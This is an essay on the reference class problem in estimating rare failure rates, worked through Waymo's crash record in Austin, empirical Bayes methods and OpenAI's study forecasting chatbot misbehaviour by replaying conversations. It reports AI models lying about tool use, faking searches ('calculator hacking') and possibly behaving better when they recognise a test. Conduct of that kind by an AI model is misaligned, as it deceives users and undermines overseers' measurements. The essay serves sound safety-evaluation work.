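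Safety data can have a milder form of the same flaw. Suppose a developer withdraws every model that causes a serious incident, then estimates a new model's risk from the models still in service. The developer has used the outcome to select the members of this class, even though "models in service" sounds like a natural one. The class's failure rate will be close to zero for the same reason as in Eric's class.

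Kyburg and Pollock restricted which classes count in different ways, but both ruled out classes formed by joining alternatives with "or", such as "jaundiced without hepatitis, or identical to Eric". Bacchus and colleagues object that this also excludes useful information. In their example, the inherited disease Tay-Sachs appears only among babies of two populations, Jews of east European descent and French Canadians from a particular region. It affects 2% of babies in the two combined. If that is the only figure available, a doctor could not use it for a patient from one of the populations, because the class is "one population or the other". Kyburg conceded that his restrictions did not remove the problem completely.

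A simpler rule, banning any class whose definition mentions the outcome, would handle Eric and the withdrawn models but would still be too weak. Waymo's driverless cars had no crashes in 454,000 miles in Phoenix in 2022. A class made up of those miles and the next mile in Austin has an observed crash rate of zero, and its definition doesn't mention crashes, but it contains no information about Austin.

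Thorn describes the general recipe, which combines a large set with a known high or low frequency and a small set that contains the case and about which little is known. The large set determines the frequency of the combined class, whatever the case is like. He thinks it is possible to state formal criteria that exclude such classes.

The outcome can be gerrymandered as well. Thorn points out that more than 90% of Mondays are workdays, so more than 90% are either workdays or Aristotle's birthday. If next Monday is a holiday, careless direct inference would lead us to conclude that it is very probably Aristotle's birthday. A safety report could make a similar mistake by counting a common harmless event and a rare dangerous one together as "incidents", then applying the combined rate to the dangerous event after ruling out the harmless one.

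### Random worlds

In response to these problems, Bacchus and colleagues argued that reference classes are part of one proposed solution rather than part of the problem, and that a method can do without them. They proposed one such method, called *random-worlds*.

1. Write down everything known, including both statistics and facts about individuals.
2. List every possible world with *N* individuals, where a world is one complete way of assigning properties to them all.
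3. Keep the worlds that agree with what is known, and treat them as equally likely.
4. Calculate the fraction of these worlds in which the claim is true, and find the value this fraction approaches as *N* grows.

In Eric's case, about 80% of jaundiced patients have hepatitis in every remaining world. Nothing distinguishes Eric from the other patients, so he has it in about 80% of those worlds. The gerrymandered class doesn't change this result, because its near-zero rate already held in all of these worlds and so eliminates none of them. The preference for specific information also follows from the method as a theorem, so it needs no separate rule.

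Its main assumption is the *principle of indifference*, which gives equal probability to possibilities that one has no reason to distinguish. Like the classical theory of probability, it depends on how one divides up the possibilities, but Bacchus and colleagues think it is reasonable for a finite set of worlds when the written knowledge includes everything.

For rare failures, the more serious difficulty is that the method doesn't learn from a record. Suppose the written knowledge lists the outcomes of past miles but gives no general crash rate. The method then treats all patterns of outcomes for the remaining miles as equally likely, and half of them include a crash in the next mile, so the probability of a crash stays at 50% even after a million safe miles. Bacchus and colleagues concentrated on the step from known statistics to individuals and largely left learning aside. Someone must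 therefore supply the crash rate for Austin before their method can be used, and there is no reliable figure for it.

### Classes that overlap

We can't choose the narrower class in Venn's harder case, where two classes overlap and neither contains the other. Counting the features that define each class doesn't help. Buchholz points out that "men who weigh more than 80 kilograms" and "men with dark hair" each add one feature to the class of all men, but that doesn't make them equally narrow.

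AI developers face this problem whenever they change the model and the setting separately. Suppose a developer wants to know how often a new agent, model B, will take an unauthorised action on a company's live network. In an isolated test environment, B did so in 5 of 1,000 runs, or 0.5%, with an interval of 0.16% to 1.2%. On live networks, the older model A did so in 40 of 1,000 runs, or 4%, with an interval of 2.9% to 5.4%. Nobody has yet run B on a live network. The planned run belongs to both the class of B's runs and the class of live-network runs, but the developer has no data from runs that belong to both.

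Kyburg illustrates conflicting reference classes with a man who is both a Quaker and a Republican, when 90% of Quakers and 20% of Republicans are pacifists. Bacchus and colleagues complained that Kyburg's system returns the whole range from 0% to 100% in such cases. Kyburg's *Evidential Probability* (1991) offered a set of rules for finding the correct class. *A Modification to Evidential Probability* (Murtezaoğlu and Kyburg, 2013) explains that his view by then was less extreme. When intervals conflict and no class contains another, he takes the shortest interval that covers the conflicting ones.

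Murtezaoğlu and Kyburg give the example of a hungry person deciding whether to eat some berries. Based on past samples, 70% to 90% of red berries are good to eat, as are 70% to 75% of berries from the region, 35% to 45% of soft berries and 30% to 50% of berries picked on rainy days. These berries are red, soft and local, and it is raining. Kyburg's 1991 method gives a range of 30% to 90%. Murtezaoğlu and Kyburg first drop any interval that contains a narrower one. This removes the figures for red berries and rainy days, and the resulting range is 35% to 75%.

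For model B, either version gives 0.16% to 5.4%. This interval reflects the disagreement between the classes, but it isn't much help because the upper end is 33 times the lower end. The true rate could also fall outside it, as Murtezaoğlu and Kyburg acknowledge. B might fail on live networks more than 5.4% of the time, for example if it is better than A at finding ways in and behaves well only when isolated.

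Another approach is to combine the two frequencies into one. Loui derived a formula from Kyburg's earlier rules for classes with frequencies *x* and *y*:

*xy* ÷ (1 − *x* − *y* + 2*xy*)

Counting random worlds gives the same result when the case is the only member of both classes. Bacchus and colleagues use the example of Fred, who smokes heavily and has high cholesterol. In the example, 15% of people with high cholesterol and 9% of heavy smokers get heart disease. Fred must be in both the 15% and the 9% in worlds where he gets heart disease, and in both the 85% and the 91% in worlds where he doesn't. The probability that he gets it is therefore 0.15 × 0.09 ÷ (0.15 × 0.09 + 0.85 × 0.91), or 1.7%.

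That is far below both starting figures, even though both come from risk factors. The formula treats 50% as neutral, so each frequency below 50% counts as further evidence against the disease. If we also knew that 5% of all people get heart disease, both 15% and 9% would be evidence for it. Fred's risk would then be about 25%, assuming that smoking and cholesterol are independent among people who get the disease and also among those who don't.

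The error is worse for rare failures, because all of their rates are far below 50%. For model B, the formula combines 0.5% and 4% into 0.02%, which is 24 times lower than the rate in the isolated tests. A developer who used it could make a system look safer by adding classes with low failure rates. According to Murtezaoğlu and Kyburg, Kyburg had stopped supporting this approach by 1991 because versions of it have clear counterexamples.

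Data on the other combinations would help more than any of these rules. If the developer had also run model A in the isolated environment and found a failure rate of 1%, she would know that moving to a live network multiplied A's rate by four. Applying the same multiple to B gives 2%. This assumes that the change in setting affects both models' rates by the same factor, which engineers can examine.

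The table shows the result of applying each rule to the three cases. The figures for the cities are rate ratios, and the last column shows model B's failures per run on a live network.

| Rule | Austin | San Francisco | Model B on a live network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reichenbach | 1.04 if two crashes are adequate, otherwise 0.32 | 0.65 if 25 crashes are adequate, otherwise 0.32 | No answer |
| Salmon | 0.25 if pooled with Phoenix, 0.67 if pooled with San Francisco | 0.65 | No answer, because both features are relevant and nobody has data on the combination |
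| Kyburg | 0.25 to 0.40 | 0.42 to 0.96 | 0.16% to 5.4% |
| Pollock | 0.32 unless the city's own frequency is known | 0.65 if the city's own frequency is known | No answer |
| Thorn | About 0.32 | About 0.42, treating the interval as firm limits | No answer |
| Wallmann | Between 0.32 and 1.04, depending on the prior | Between 0.32 and 0.65, depending on the prior | No answer |
| Random worlds | 0.25 to 0.40, if given as a known frequency | 0.42 to 0.96, if given as a known frequency | 0.02%, if the classes share only this case |

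## Blending broad and narrow classes

Choosing one class means neglecting data from the others. If the official uses only Austin's two crashes, she ignores 62 crashes by the same company's cars in other cities. If she uses the rate for the whole fleet, Austin's own record has little effect. Statisticians often take a weighted average of the two rates. This is called *shrinkage* because it moves the narrow class's estimate towards the broad class's. The less data the narrow class has, the further its estimate moves. Shrinkage also avoids the jump that one more crash in Austin would cause under Kyburg's rule.

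### Why an average can beat both classes

Austin's own rate ratio of 1.04 depends heavily on chance. The combined ratio for Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles, 0.33, depends on chance much less, but Austin may differ from those cities. Because the two errors have separate causes, an average of the two ratios can be a more accurate estimate for Austin than either alone.

Let *V* be the variance that luck adds to the narrow class's estimate, and *T* the variance of the true ratios between cities. The expected squared error is smallest when the weight on the narrow class is

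*w* = *T* ÷ (*T* + *V*)

Suppose the true ratios vary between cities with a standard deviation of 0.2, so *T* is 0.04. Human drivers would have had about 1.93 crashes over Waymo's miles in Austin. If Austin's true ratio is near 0.33, the observed ratio has a variance from chance of about 0.33 ÷ 1.93, or 0.17. Austin's record then gets a weight of 19%.

The typical error would be 0.41 using Austin alone, 0.20 using the other cities alone and 0.18 using the blend. The blend is only slightly better than the broad class because Austin has so little data. San Francisco has 20 times as many expected crashes, and the same formula would put 82% of the weight on its own record.

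### The gamma-Poisson formula

A Bayesian calculation leads to the same weight and also gives a range for the answer. Let *x* be the number of observed failures and *E* the number expected at the comparison rate, which here is the human one. If the system's true rate ratio is *r*, the count follows a Poisson distribution with mean *rE*. The probability of the observed count is therefore proportional to

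*r*^*x* e^(−*Er*)

The other classes supply a prior distribution for *r*. A *gamma distribution* is convenient because it has a similar form, giving each value of *r* a weight proportional to

*r*^(*a*−1) e^(−*br*)

Its mean is *a*/*b* and its variance is *a*/*b*². Multiplying the two expressions gives the updated distribution:

*r*^(*x*+*a*−1) e^(−(*E*+*b*)*r*)

This is another gamma distribution, with *x* + *a* in place of *a* and *E* + *b* in place of *b*. Its mean is the blended estimate:

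(*x* + *a*) ÷ (*E* + *b*)

The prior thus has the same effect as *a* extra failures in a period when people would have had *b*. (The priors used earlier for records with no failures are the special case where *b* is zero.) The estimate can also be written as a weighted average of the narrow class's ratio, *x*/*E*, and the broad class's, *a*/*b*:

[*E* ÷ (*E* + *b*)] × *x*/*E* + [*b* ÷ (*E* + *b*)] × *a*/*b*

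More exposure in the narrow class raises *E*, which gives that class's record more weight. The value of *b* is the prior's mean divided by its variance, so *b* is large when the other classes have similar failure rates, and the estimate then stays close to theirs.

### The estimate for Austin

The counts and mileages that Teoh and colleagues published are enough to do the whole calculation.

1. **Find *E*.** Waymo drove 0.555 million miles in Austin, where people crashed 3.48 times per million miles, so *E* is 1.93.
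2. **Find the mean of the other cities.** Human drivers would have had 130.7 crashes over Waymo's miles in Phoenix, 38.4 in San Francisco and 20.7 in Los Angeles, or 189.9 in total. Waymo had 62, which gives a mean ratio of 0.33.
3. **Find their spread.** The three ratios are 0.24, 0.65 and 0.29, with a variance of 0.051. Luck alone would produce a variance of about 0.011. Subtracting it leaves 0.040, a standard deviation of 0.2.
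4. **Convert to *a* and *b*.** Dividing the mean by the variance gives *b* = 8.2, and multiplying that by the mean gives *a* = 2.7.
5. **Blend.** The estimate is (2 + 2.7) ÷ (1.93 + 8.2), or 0.46.

On this estimate, Waymo's crash rate in Austin is 0.46 times the human rate. About 95% of the updated distribution for this ratio lies between 0.14 and 0.97, whereas the interval from Austin's two crashes alone was 0.13 to 3.7. Multiplying the human rate by 0.46 gives 1.6 crashes per million miles, or about a 1 in 620,000 chance of a crash in the next mile.

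Each additional crash would have raised the ratio by about 0.10. It would have been 0.56 with three crashes and 0.26 with none.

The mean and the spread both come from the other cities, but the spread is much harder to estimate. The table repeats the calculation with half and double the spread.

| Spread between cities | *a* | *b* | Weight on Austin's record | Estimate | Range with 95% probability |
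|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.7 | 32.6 | 6% | 0.37 | 0.19 to 0.59 |
| 0.2 | 2.7 | 8.2 | 19% | 0.46 | 0.14 to 0.97 |
| 0.4 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 49% | 0.67 | 0.12 to 1.7 |

Only the last row leaves a real chance that Waymo's cars crash more often than people in Austin.

### Three cities barely determine the spread

The spread measures how much cities differ, so its sample size is three cities, not 62 crashes. If the three values come from a normal distribution, a 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation runs from about half the observed value to more than six times it. Blending relies on this spread to make up for the small number of crashes in Austin, but three cities are too few to estimate it precisely.

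The estimated spread of 0.2 comes entirely from San Francisco. Phoenix and Los Angeles differ by less than chance alone would produce, so without San Francisco the estimated spread is zero. The formula then gives Austin's record no weight, and Austin's estimate is 0.24, the pooled ratio for Phoenix and Los Angeles.

San Francisco's human benchmark is also in doubt. Chen and colleagues give a higher figure for human drivers there, which would lower Waymo's ratio in the city from 0.65 to 0.27. The spread would again be zero, and the estimate for Austin would be 0.25.

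A different correction has the opposite effect. Teoh and colleagues note that the mileage figures for human drivers in Phoenix and San Francisco changed sharply in 2024, possibly because of a data error or a change in state reporting. Waymo drove most of its miles in those cities that year. Matching the human rate to Waymo's miles year by year raises San Francisco's ratio to 0.73 and the spread to 0.26, and Austin's estimate becomes 0.52. The official could therefore report anything from 0.25 to 0.52 for Austin using the same Austin data.

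The calculation so far is an example of *empirical Bayes*, which estimates *a* and *b* from data and then treats them as known. A *hierarchical model* treats *a* and *b* as uncertain too. In a simple version, the official could hold the mean at 0.33 and start with equal confidence in spreads of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. The counts in the three larger cities are about equally probable under the first two spreads, and about a fifth as probable under the third. Austin's own count is almost equally probable under all three. Averaging over the spreads, with less weight on the third, gives 0.43. This reflects her uncertainty about the spread better than picking one would, but the answer still depends on which spreads she thought possible at the start.

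More classes would give a more precise estimate of how much failure rates vary between them. Suppose a developer has tested a language model on 20 topics, and its true failure rates average 1% with an estimated standard deviation of 1%. The interval for that standard deviation runs from about 0.75% to 1.5%. On a new topic, the model gives no dangerous answers to 50 prompts.

For separate trials like these, the *beta distribution* replaces the gamma, and the blended estimate is (*x* + *a*) ÷ (*n* + *a* + *b*) for *x* failures in *n* trials. The 20 topics give an *a* of about 1 and a *b* of about 97, so the estimate for the new topic is 0.7%. Three failures in 50 trials would raise the estimate to 2.7%, compared with a raw rate of 6%.

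### What happened later in Austin

Waymo had driven 21.1 million miles in Austin by June 2026, 38 times the distance in the IIHS data. Its injury crash rate there was 84% below the human benchmark, and its rate of crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle was 90% below. These rates imply that Waymo had 11 injury crashes and five airbag crashes in Austin.

Taken at face value, these results mean all the earlier estimates were too high. The other cities' ratio of 0.33 was closest, followed by the blend at 0.46 and Austin's own ratio of 1.04.

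This is only a rough check, because the outcomes differ. The earlier estimates were for police-reportable crashes, and Waymo compares better with human drivers on injuries than on crashes in general. The hub also adjusts its human benchmark for location and, for injuries, for underreporting. Waymo did the analysis itself, and its software and service area changed over the period.

A closer check uses injuries for both the early estimate and the later result. In the IIHS data, Waymo had 14 injury crashes in the other three cities, where human drivers would have had about 68, a ratio of 0.21. The three cities' injury ratios differ by less than chance would produce, so the estimated spread is zero and the blend for Austin is also 0.21. The hub's later figure was 0.16, which rises to 0.24 without its correction for unreported injuries but with the adjustment for location. The early estimate falls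 between these two figures.

Austin's early record had no injury crashes, so a forecast based on it alone would have been zero. That forecast would have been too low, and a forecast of all crashes from the same record would have been too high. One would expect such errors from only half a million miles. This doesn't prove that the broad class is always better. A blend should have smaller errors on average over many cities, but the broad class can easily be more accurate in any one of them.

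### Practice in nuclear plants and on roads

Nuclear engineers have a similar problem with pumps and valves that seldom fail. They build a prior from *generic data*, which come from similar equipment across the industry, and update it with *plant-specific data*, which come from the plant they are assessing.

Suppose pumps of one type fail twice per million hours on average, and the standard deviation between plants is also two. Then *a* is 1 and *b* is half a million hours. A plant with two failures in 100,000 hours has a raw rate of 20 per million, but the blended estimate is (1 + 2) ÷ (0.5 + 0.1), or 5 per million. If the plant had no failures in that time, its raw rate would be zero, but the blended estimate would be 1.7 per million.

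The standard American reference is NUREG/CR-6823, a handbook on estimating the inputs to nuclear risk assessments. Idaho National Laboratory's web page *Other Documents* (last revised May 2024) lists it among the methods documents for the laboratory's updates on operating experience.

Road engineers use empirical Bayes to estimate how dangerous a junction or stretch of road is. According to *Crash Frequency Models Part 2* (2021), researchers in England introduced the method in 1981, and the Canadian engineer Ezra Hauer refined it over the following decade.

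Hauer (1990), in *Empirical Bayes Approach to the Estimation of "Unsafety"*, works through the case of a railway crossing in an American city. It has one track, two trains and 550 cars a day, and warning signs but no lights. It had two accidents in five years, while similar crossings averaged 0.1195, with a variance of 0.0275 between crossings. The weight on the similar crossings is

0.1195 ÷ (0.1195 + 0.0275) = 0.81

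The estimate is therefore 0.81 × 0.1195 + 0.19 × 2, or 0.48 accidents in five years. That is four times the average for similar crossings but about a quarter of the two that happened. The estimate's standard deviation is 0.30, compared with 1.4 for an estimate based only on the two accidents. By coincidence, the crossing has the same count as Austin, and its record gets the same 19% weight.

*Estimating safety by the empirical Bayes method*, by Hauer, Harwood and colleagues, describes two advantages of the method. It makes estimates more precise, and it corrects for *regression to the mean*. Engineers tend to inspect a site after an unusually bad run of accidents. Some of that run was probably bad luck, so the count usually falls afterwards even if nobody changes anything. The correction matters most when the accident record is the reason for studying the site. The same caution applies to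 Austin, which attracts attention because it is the only city where Waymo's crash rate exceeded the human rate.

*Crash Frequency Models Part 2* also reports the objection that analysts often use the data twice, first to estimate the average across sites and then to blend each site's count with that average. This hardly matters with thousands of crossings, because one site has little effect on the average, but it could matter with only a few cities. The prior in the Austin calculation was therefore based on the other three cities.

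### Choosing the broad class

Blending still requires someone to choose the broad class. Hauer acknowledges this with an example that recalls Venn's John Smith. A 22-year-old Ontario man called Smith had no accidents as a driver in 1984. Drivers in the province averaged 0.0606 accidents that year, 22-year-olds 0.0840 and 22-year-old men 0.1152. The average for 22-year-old men seems the best one to blend with Smith's own record.

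But married men tend to have fewer accidents, and Ontario didn't record marital status. If Smith mentions that he is married, he no longer fits any class for which the province has data. Hauer concludes that the choice is partly arbitrary "either in practice or in principle", and that analysts should not pretend otherwise.

The choice of reference group can change the estimate a good deal. The United States had more than 200,000 railway crossings, but no large group of them exactly matched the crossing in Hauer's example. The nearest group contained about 10,000 crossings with one or two trains and up to 1,000 cars a day. It averaged 0.0181 accidents a year, compared with the 0.0239 Hauer used, and had a larger variance. Using this group's figures in his formula raises the estimate for the crossing from 0.48 to 0.72.

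Hauer used regression to fit an equation that predicts the mean from each crossing's traffic and other features, instead of averaging over a group. He estimated the variance from the differences between the predictions and the actual counts. The equation gives an average for crossings with exactly two trains and 550 cars a day, even if hardly any such crossings exist. He called such groups "imaginary" reference populations.

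The same approach could predict Waymo's ratio in a new city from features such as traffic density, but four cities are far too few to fit an equation. The approach also requires judgement about which features and what form of equation to use.

### When blending misleads

The formula assumes that the narrow class comes from the same population as the others. If it differs in kind, shrinkage moves the estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose Waymo had crashed six times in Austin instead of twice. Average human drivers would have had only a 1.4% chance of six or more crashes over that distance, and the city's own ratio would have been 3.1. Yet the blend would have been 0.86, suggesting that the cars were still safer than people. A problem specific to Austin, such as a mapping fault, could cause such a record, and the other cities' good records would partly hide it.

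A large class can also have too much influence. If the official adds the other cities' crashes to Austin's, she treats 190 expected crashes elsewhere as though they were expected in Austin, and Austin's own record then has a weight of 1%. The gamma prior limits the other cities' influence with a *b* of 8.2, because no amount of data from those cities can show how much Austin differs from them.

The mean of 0.33 mostly reflects Phoenix, which accounts for 69% of the expected crashes in the other three cities. Giving each city equal weight raises the mean to 0.39 and Austin's estimate to 0.50. But equal weighting can give too much influence to classes with little data. Hauer found a related problem in road accident models in *Overdispersion in modelling accidents on road sections and in empirical bayes estimation*. Assuming the same spread parameter for every road section gives very short sections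 too much influence on the fitted model and long ones too little.

Both problems can occur together with AI agents. Suppose someone estimates the failure rate for an agent with an open internet connection by pooling the UK AI Security Institute's 10 failures in 122 runs with Anthropic's six in 141,006. The combined rate is 0.011%, about 700 times lower than the institute's rate. Most of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests had no open connection, so the combined rate would be misleading, and the large number of runs would make it look precise.

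### Discounts, mixtures and checks

One remedy is to multiply the prior's *a* and *b* by the same fraction, which keeps the broad class's mean but gives it less weight. Halving them raises Austin's estimate from 0.46 to 0.55. Quartering them gives 0.67, the same as doubling the spread to 0.4. The fraction expresses how relevant the analyst thinks the other cities are. She can't estimate it from the crash data, so she should choose it before seeing which value gives a convenient answer.

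A *mixture* handles the possibility of a difference in kind more directly. The official might give 90% probability to the prior from the other cities and 10% to a much wider prior centred on the human rate, with *a* and *b* both equal to 1. After seeing the count, she updates both priors, as well as the probability of each according to how well it predicted the count.

| Crashes in Austin | City's own ratio | Simple blend | Mixture | Probability that Austin differs in kind |
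|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.04 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 14% |
| 6 (hypothetical) | 3.1 | 0.86 | 2.2 | 86% |

The mixture stays fairly close to the simple blend with two crashes, but with six it gives little weight to the other cities. The 10% is still a judgement, but the crash count can outweigh it.

The official should also check whether the prior and the data conflict before combining them. The prior from the other cities implies a 14% chance of at least two crashes in Austin, so the actual count of two is not especially surprising. It implies only about a 1 in 1,500 chance of six or more. If Austin had that many, the official should look for a cause, such as a local fault or an error in the mileage, before reporting any blend.

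Like the test for relevant features under Salmon's rule, this check can easily miss a real difference when there is so little data. With a 5% threshold, it would flag three or more crashes, but cars that crashed as often as people in Austin would still have a 70% chance of having fewer than three.

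## Checking the choice against later outcomes

A developer who releases a model soon sees how often it fails, and can compare that rate with the one predicted from each reference class. Austin's later record allowed one such comparison, but a poor method can easily give the closest prediction once by luck. It is more reliable to make many predictions, fix them before anyone looks at the outcomes, and score every candidate class on the same outcomes.

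### Three forecasts of a new model's failures

OpenAI ran this kind of check on its own models. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compared three sources for estimating how often a new ChatGPT model would misbehave.

- **The previous model's rate** comes from real conversations, but with a different model.
- **Difficult prompts** test the new model, but on messages chosen because they had made earlier models misbehave. The researchers converted the results into forecasts by fitting a line, for each behaviour, between three earlier models' test results and their rates in real use (both on a logarithmic scale).
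- **Replayed conversations** test the new model on an ordinary sample of what people had recently written to the old one. The researchers call this *deployment simulation*.

The first two sources are overlapping classes, like those for model B earlier, where one class had the right model and the other had the right setting. Replaying conversations creates data for the overlap in five steps.

1. Sample users' messages at random from recent conversations with the old model, keeping everything that came before each message and deleting everything after it.
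2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Fix a grading procedure for each kind, and use the share of replies that show it as the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same grading to the new model's real replies and compare the two rates.

The study tracked 20 behaviours across three releases, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which makes 60 forecasts. Eleven of the behaviours concerned harmful content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and nine concerned the model's own conduct, such as inventing a tool's results. The forecasts for the first two releases were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team fixed its final forecasts after the release but before looking at the outcomes.

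OpenAI's summary of the work, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), gives a median error of a factor of 1.5. If a behaviour occurs in 10 of every 100,000 replies, a forecast off by that factor would be about 7 or 15. The table shows some of the GPT-5.4 forecasts, in cases per 100,000 replies. Difficult prompts were available for only nine of the behaviours.

| Behaviour | Previous model's rate | Difficult prompts | Replayed conversations | Actual rate |
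|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | – | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | – | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | – | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 47.6 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 18.6 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 13.3 | 0.7 | 12.0 | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had run a search. The estimate of its rate from replayed conversations was too low by a factor of 21, the largest error for this release.

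### Which source predicted better

Estimates from replayed conversations were closer to the real rate than the previous model's rate was for 11 of the 20 behaviours, and closer than estimates from difficult prompts for 6 of 9. For behaviours whose real rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 since the previous model, they were closer in 8 of 11 comparisons with the previous model's rate and in all 4 with difficult prompts. OpenAI emphasises these behaviours because they matter most for deciding whether to release a model.

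But nobody knows before a release which rates will change. Selecting only behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 also biases the comparison against the previous model's rate, because that rate was wrong by at least that factor for every behaviour selected. For the nine behaviours whose rates changed less, the replayed conversations gave the better estimate only three times.

A fairer selection would use only what a developer knows beforehand. In Williams and colleagues' tables, the replay forecast and the previous rate differed by a factor of at least 1.5 for eight behaviours, which are the cases where the choice of source matters most. Each source was closer to the later rate for four of the eight. The replay forecast was much closer for lying about tools and much further off for calculator hacking.

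The team had registered a formal test in advance. It scores a forecast *p* against *K* failures in *N* replies by

−[*K* ln *p* + (*N* − *K*) ln(1 − *p*)] ÷ *N*

A lower score means the forecast made the observed count more probable. The replay scored slightly worse than the previous model's rate when averaged over the 20 behaviours (*p* = 0.66), so the test did not support the claim that replaying is more accurate. The replay scored better than the forecast based on difficult prompts (*p* = 0.047), but the researchers don't count this as confirmation because they had corrected an error in that comparison after seeing the outcomes.

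This score gives most of its weight to common failures. Fabricated facts affected the comparison with the previous rate over 70 times as much as extremism did, even though the previous rate was wrong by a factor of about five for extremism and only 1.2 for fabricated facts. A developer concerned mainly with rare behaviours should look at them separately, because a large error in any of them can barely change the average score.

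The replay better predicted whether a behaviour would become more or less common. Among the harmful-content behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 over the three releases, it got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 for difficult prompts. Three of the six misses for difficult prompts were ties on extremism, where no model had failed any prompt. When neither of two models fails on a test set, the results can't rank them, even if one fails several times as often in real use.

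### Where the errors came from

A replay forecast can be wrong because people write different things to the new model, or because the replay differs from the real service. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by also replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The model and the conversations then match the real ones, so any remaining differences come from the replay. Those differences caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect replay, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

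Past outcomes can also reveal a steady bias. For harassment, the replay forecast was too low by a factor of 1.8 for GPT-5.1, 1.9 for GPT-5.2 and 1.7 for GPT-5.4. Multiplying the GPT-5.4 forecast by the average of the first two factors would have raised it from 36.5 to 68 cases per 100,000. The actual rate was 63.4. This correction wouldn't work for behaviours without a steady bias, such as hate, where the forecast was too low, then too high, then too low again.

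Error could also arise if a model behaves better when it recognises a test. The researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as real use or a test. It labelled 5.38% of real conversations and 5.12% of replayed ones as tests, compared with 98.9% to 100% of the items in conventional test sets, such as coding problems and scenarios designed to tempt a model into deception. They didn't include the difficult prompts in this check, and those also came from real conversations. The results are therefore a reason to prefer replayed conversations to artificial tests, but they don't explain why the replay did better than the difficult prompts.

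AI agents are harder to replay because they use tools that change things outside the conversation, and letting an unreleased agent act on live systems could cause the harm being forecast. In an experiment with about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff, a language model simulated the tools' responses, and a second model tried to tell the replayed task from the real one. The second model mistook the replay for the real task 11.6% of the time at first. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from chance, when the first model had extra help, such as a copy of the code and records of past tool responses. A realistic replay should make forecasts for agents more accurate, but the experiment tested only realism, so the forecasts still need to be checked against later outcomes.

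### What the study can't settle

OpenAI puts the lowest measurable rate at about one failure in 200,000 messages. Each of the earlier models supplied about 200,000 conversations, so a failure at that rate would appear about once. The forecasts for extremism were already close to this limit, since a rate of 0.9 per 100,000 is about two cases in 200,000, as few as Waymo's crashes in Austin. For rarer failures, a developer needs a method that extrapolates from near misses, such as the one by Jones and colleagues.

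The lowest detectable rate is higher for new kinds of misbehaviour, because one strange reply is easy to overlook. The team assumed that its search would find any new kind that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations. A behaviour has to occur about once in 35,000 replies to reliably appear that often. The search found nothing new in GPT-5.4's conversations, but there could still be many rarer problems.

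OpenAI also ran the study on its own models, chose the behaviours, used one of its models as the grader and drew on private conversations that outsiders can't inspect. The study left out business customers, developers who build on OpenAI's models, and conversations with attached files, so the rates may not apply to them. OpenAI registered the test in advance, which limited its freedom to choose a flattering analysis, and the paper discloses changes that hurt its case. One change corrected a copying error that had made the replay look better by putting the previous model's rate for fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7.

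Outsiders can run a weaker version of this check with public data. The researchers replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. The WildChat conversations are also a reference class, and they were less like the case at hand because they were older and involved different users. They came from ChatGPT users, so they may be less informative about another company's model.

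### Letting the data choose the features

The OpenAI study compared three sources that people had already proposed. An analyst may instead have a long list of features, such as city, weather or type of prompt, and want to use the record to choose which ones should define the class. Cheng (2009), in *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem*, argued that this is the same problem as *model selection* in statistics. A class defined by too many features fits the accidents of the past record and predicts new cases badly, like a curve that bends to pass through every point. Using too few features misses real patterns in the record.

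Statisticians have criteria for balancing fit against complexity. One of the best known, Akaike's, gives each model the score

2*k* − 2 ln *L*

where *k* is the number of rates the model estimates and *L* is the probability of the observed data under those rates. The lowest score is best, so each extra class has to improve 2 ln *L* by more than 2.

The table applies this to four ways of grouping the cities in the IIHS data. It treats the human crash rates as exact and assumes that cities in the same group have the same ratio of Waymo's crash rate to the human rate.

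| Grouping | Ratios estimated | Score above the best | Ratio for Austin |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four cities together | 1 | 12.4 | 0.33 |
| Each city separately | 4 | 3.5 | 1.04 |
| San Francisco alone, the rest together | 2 | 2.3 | 0.25 |
| San Francisco with Austin, Phoenix with Los Angeles | 2 | 0 | 0.67 |

The criterion clearly rules out treating all four cities alike. It also groups Austin with San Francisco, but only because of Austin's two crashes. Without them, it would have grouped Austin with Phoenix and Los Angeles, at 0.24. Austin's later injury record was well below 0.67, so grouping it with San Francisco was probably wrong.

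Model selection favours coarse classes when failures are few. Suppose a feature divides the exposure in half and doubles the failure rate in one half. With 12 failures in one half and 6 in the other, fitting separate rates improves 2 ln *L* by 2.04, just enough to justify the second rate. With 8 and 4, the ratio is the same but the improvement is only 1.36, so the criterion selects a single rate. The improvement depends here only on the number of failures, so a system that fails once in a million runs needs about 18 million runs before the criterion would normally select separate rates for a doubling. A single rate may still give the better forecast, but its selection isn't evidence that the feature is harmless.

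Cheng accepted that no criterion finds the single best class. He thought this hardly mattered in court, where each side proposes a class and the judge or jury only has to decide which is better. His full essay, *A Practical Solution to the Reference Class Problem* (2009), presents this as a framework in which the parties can contest each other's statistics. This framework could also work for a developer and a regulator, but if both propose poor classes, they will still end up with a poor one.

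Franklin (2010) replied in *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem* that it would be simpler to find the features correlated with the outcome, drop those that duplicate others, and use the class of cases that share all the remaining features. Knowledge from outside the data can also show that a feature matters, and experts or cross-examination can test that knowledge. When the resulting class is too small, the analyst has to use broader classes, which may conflict, and Franklin called the problem of combining them unsolved.

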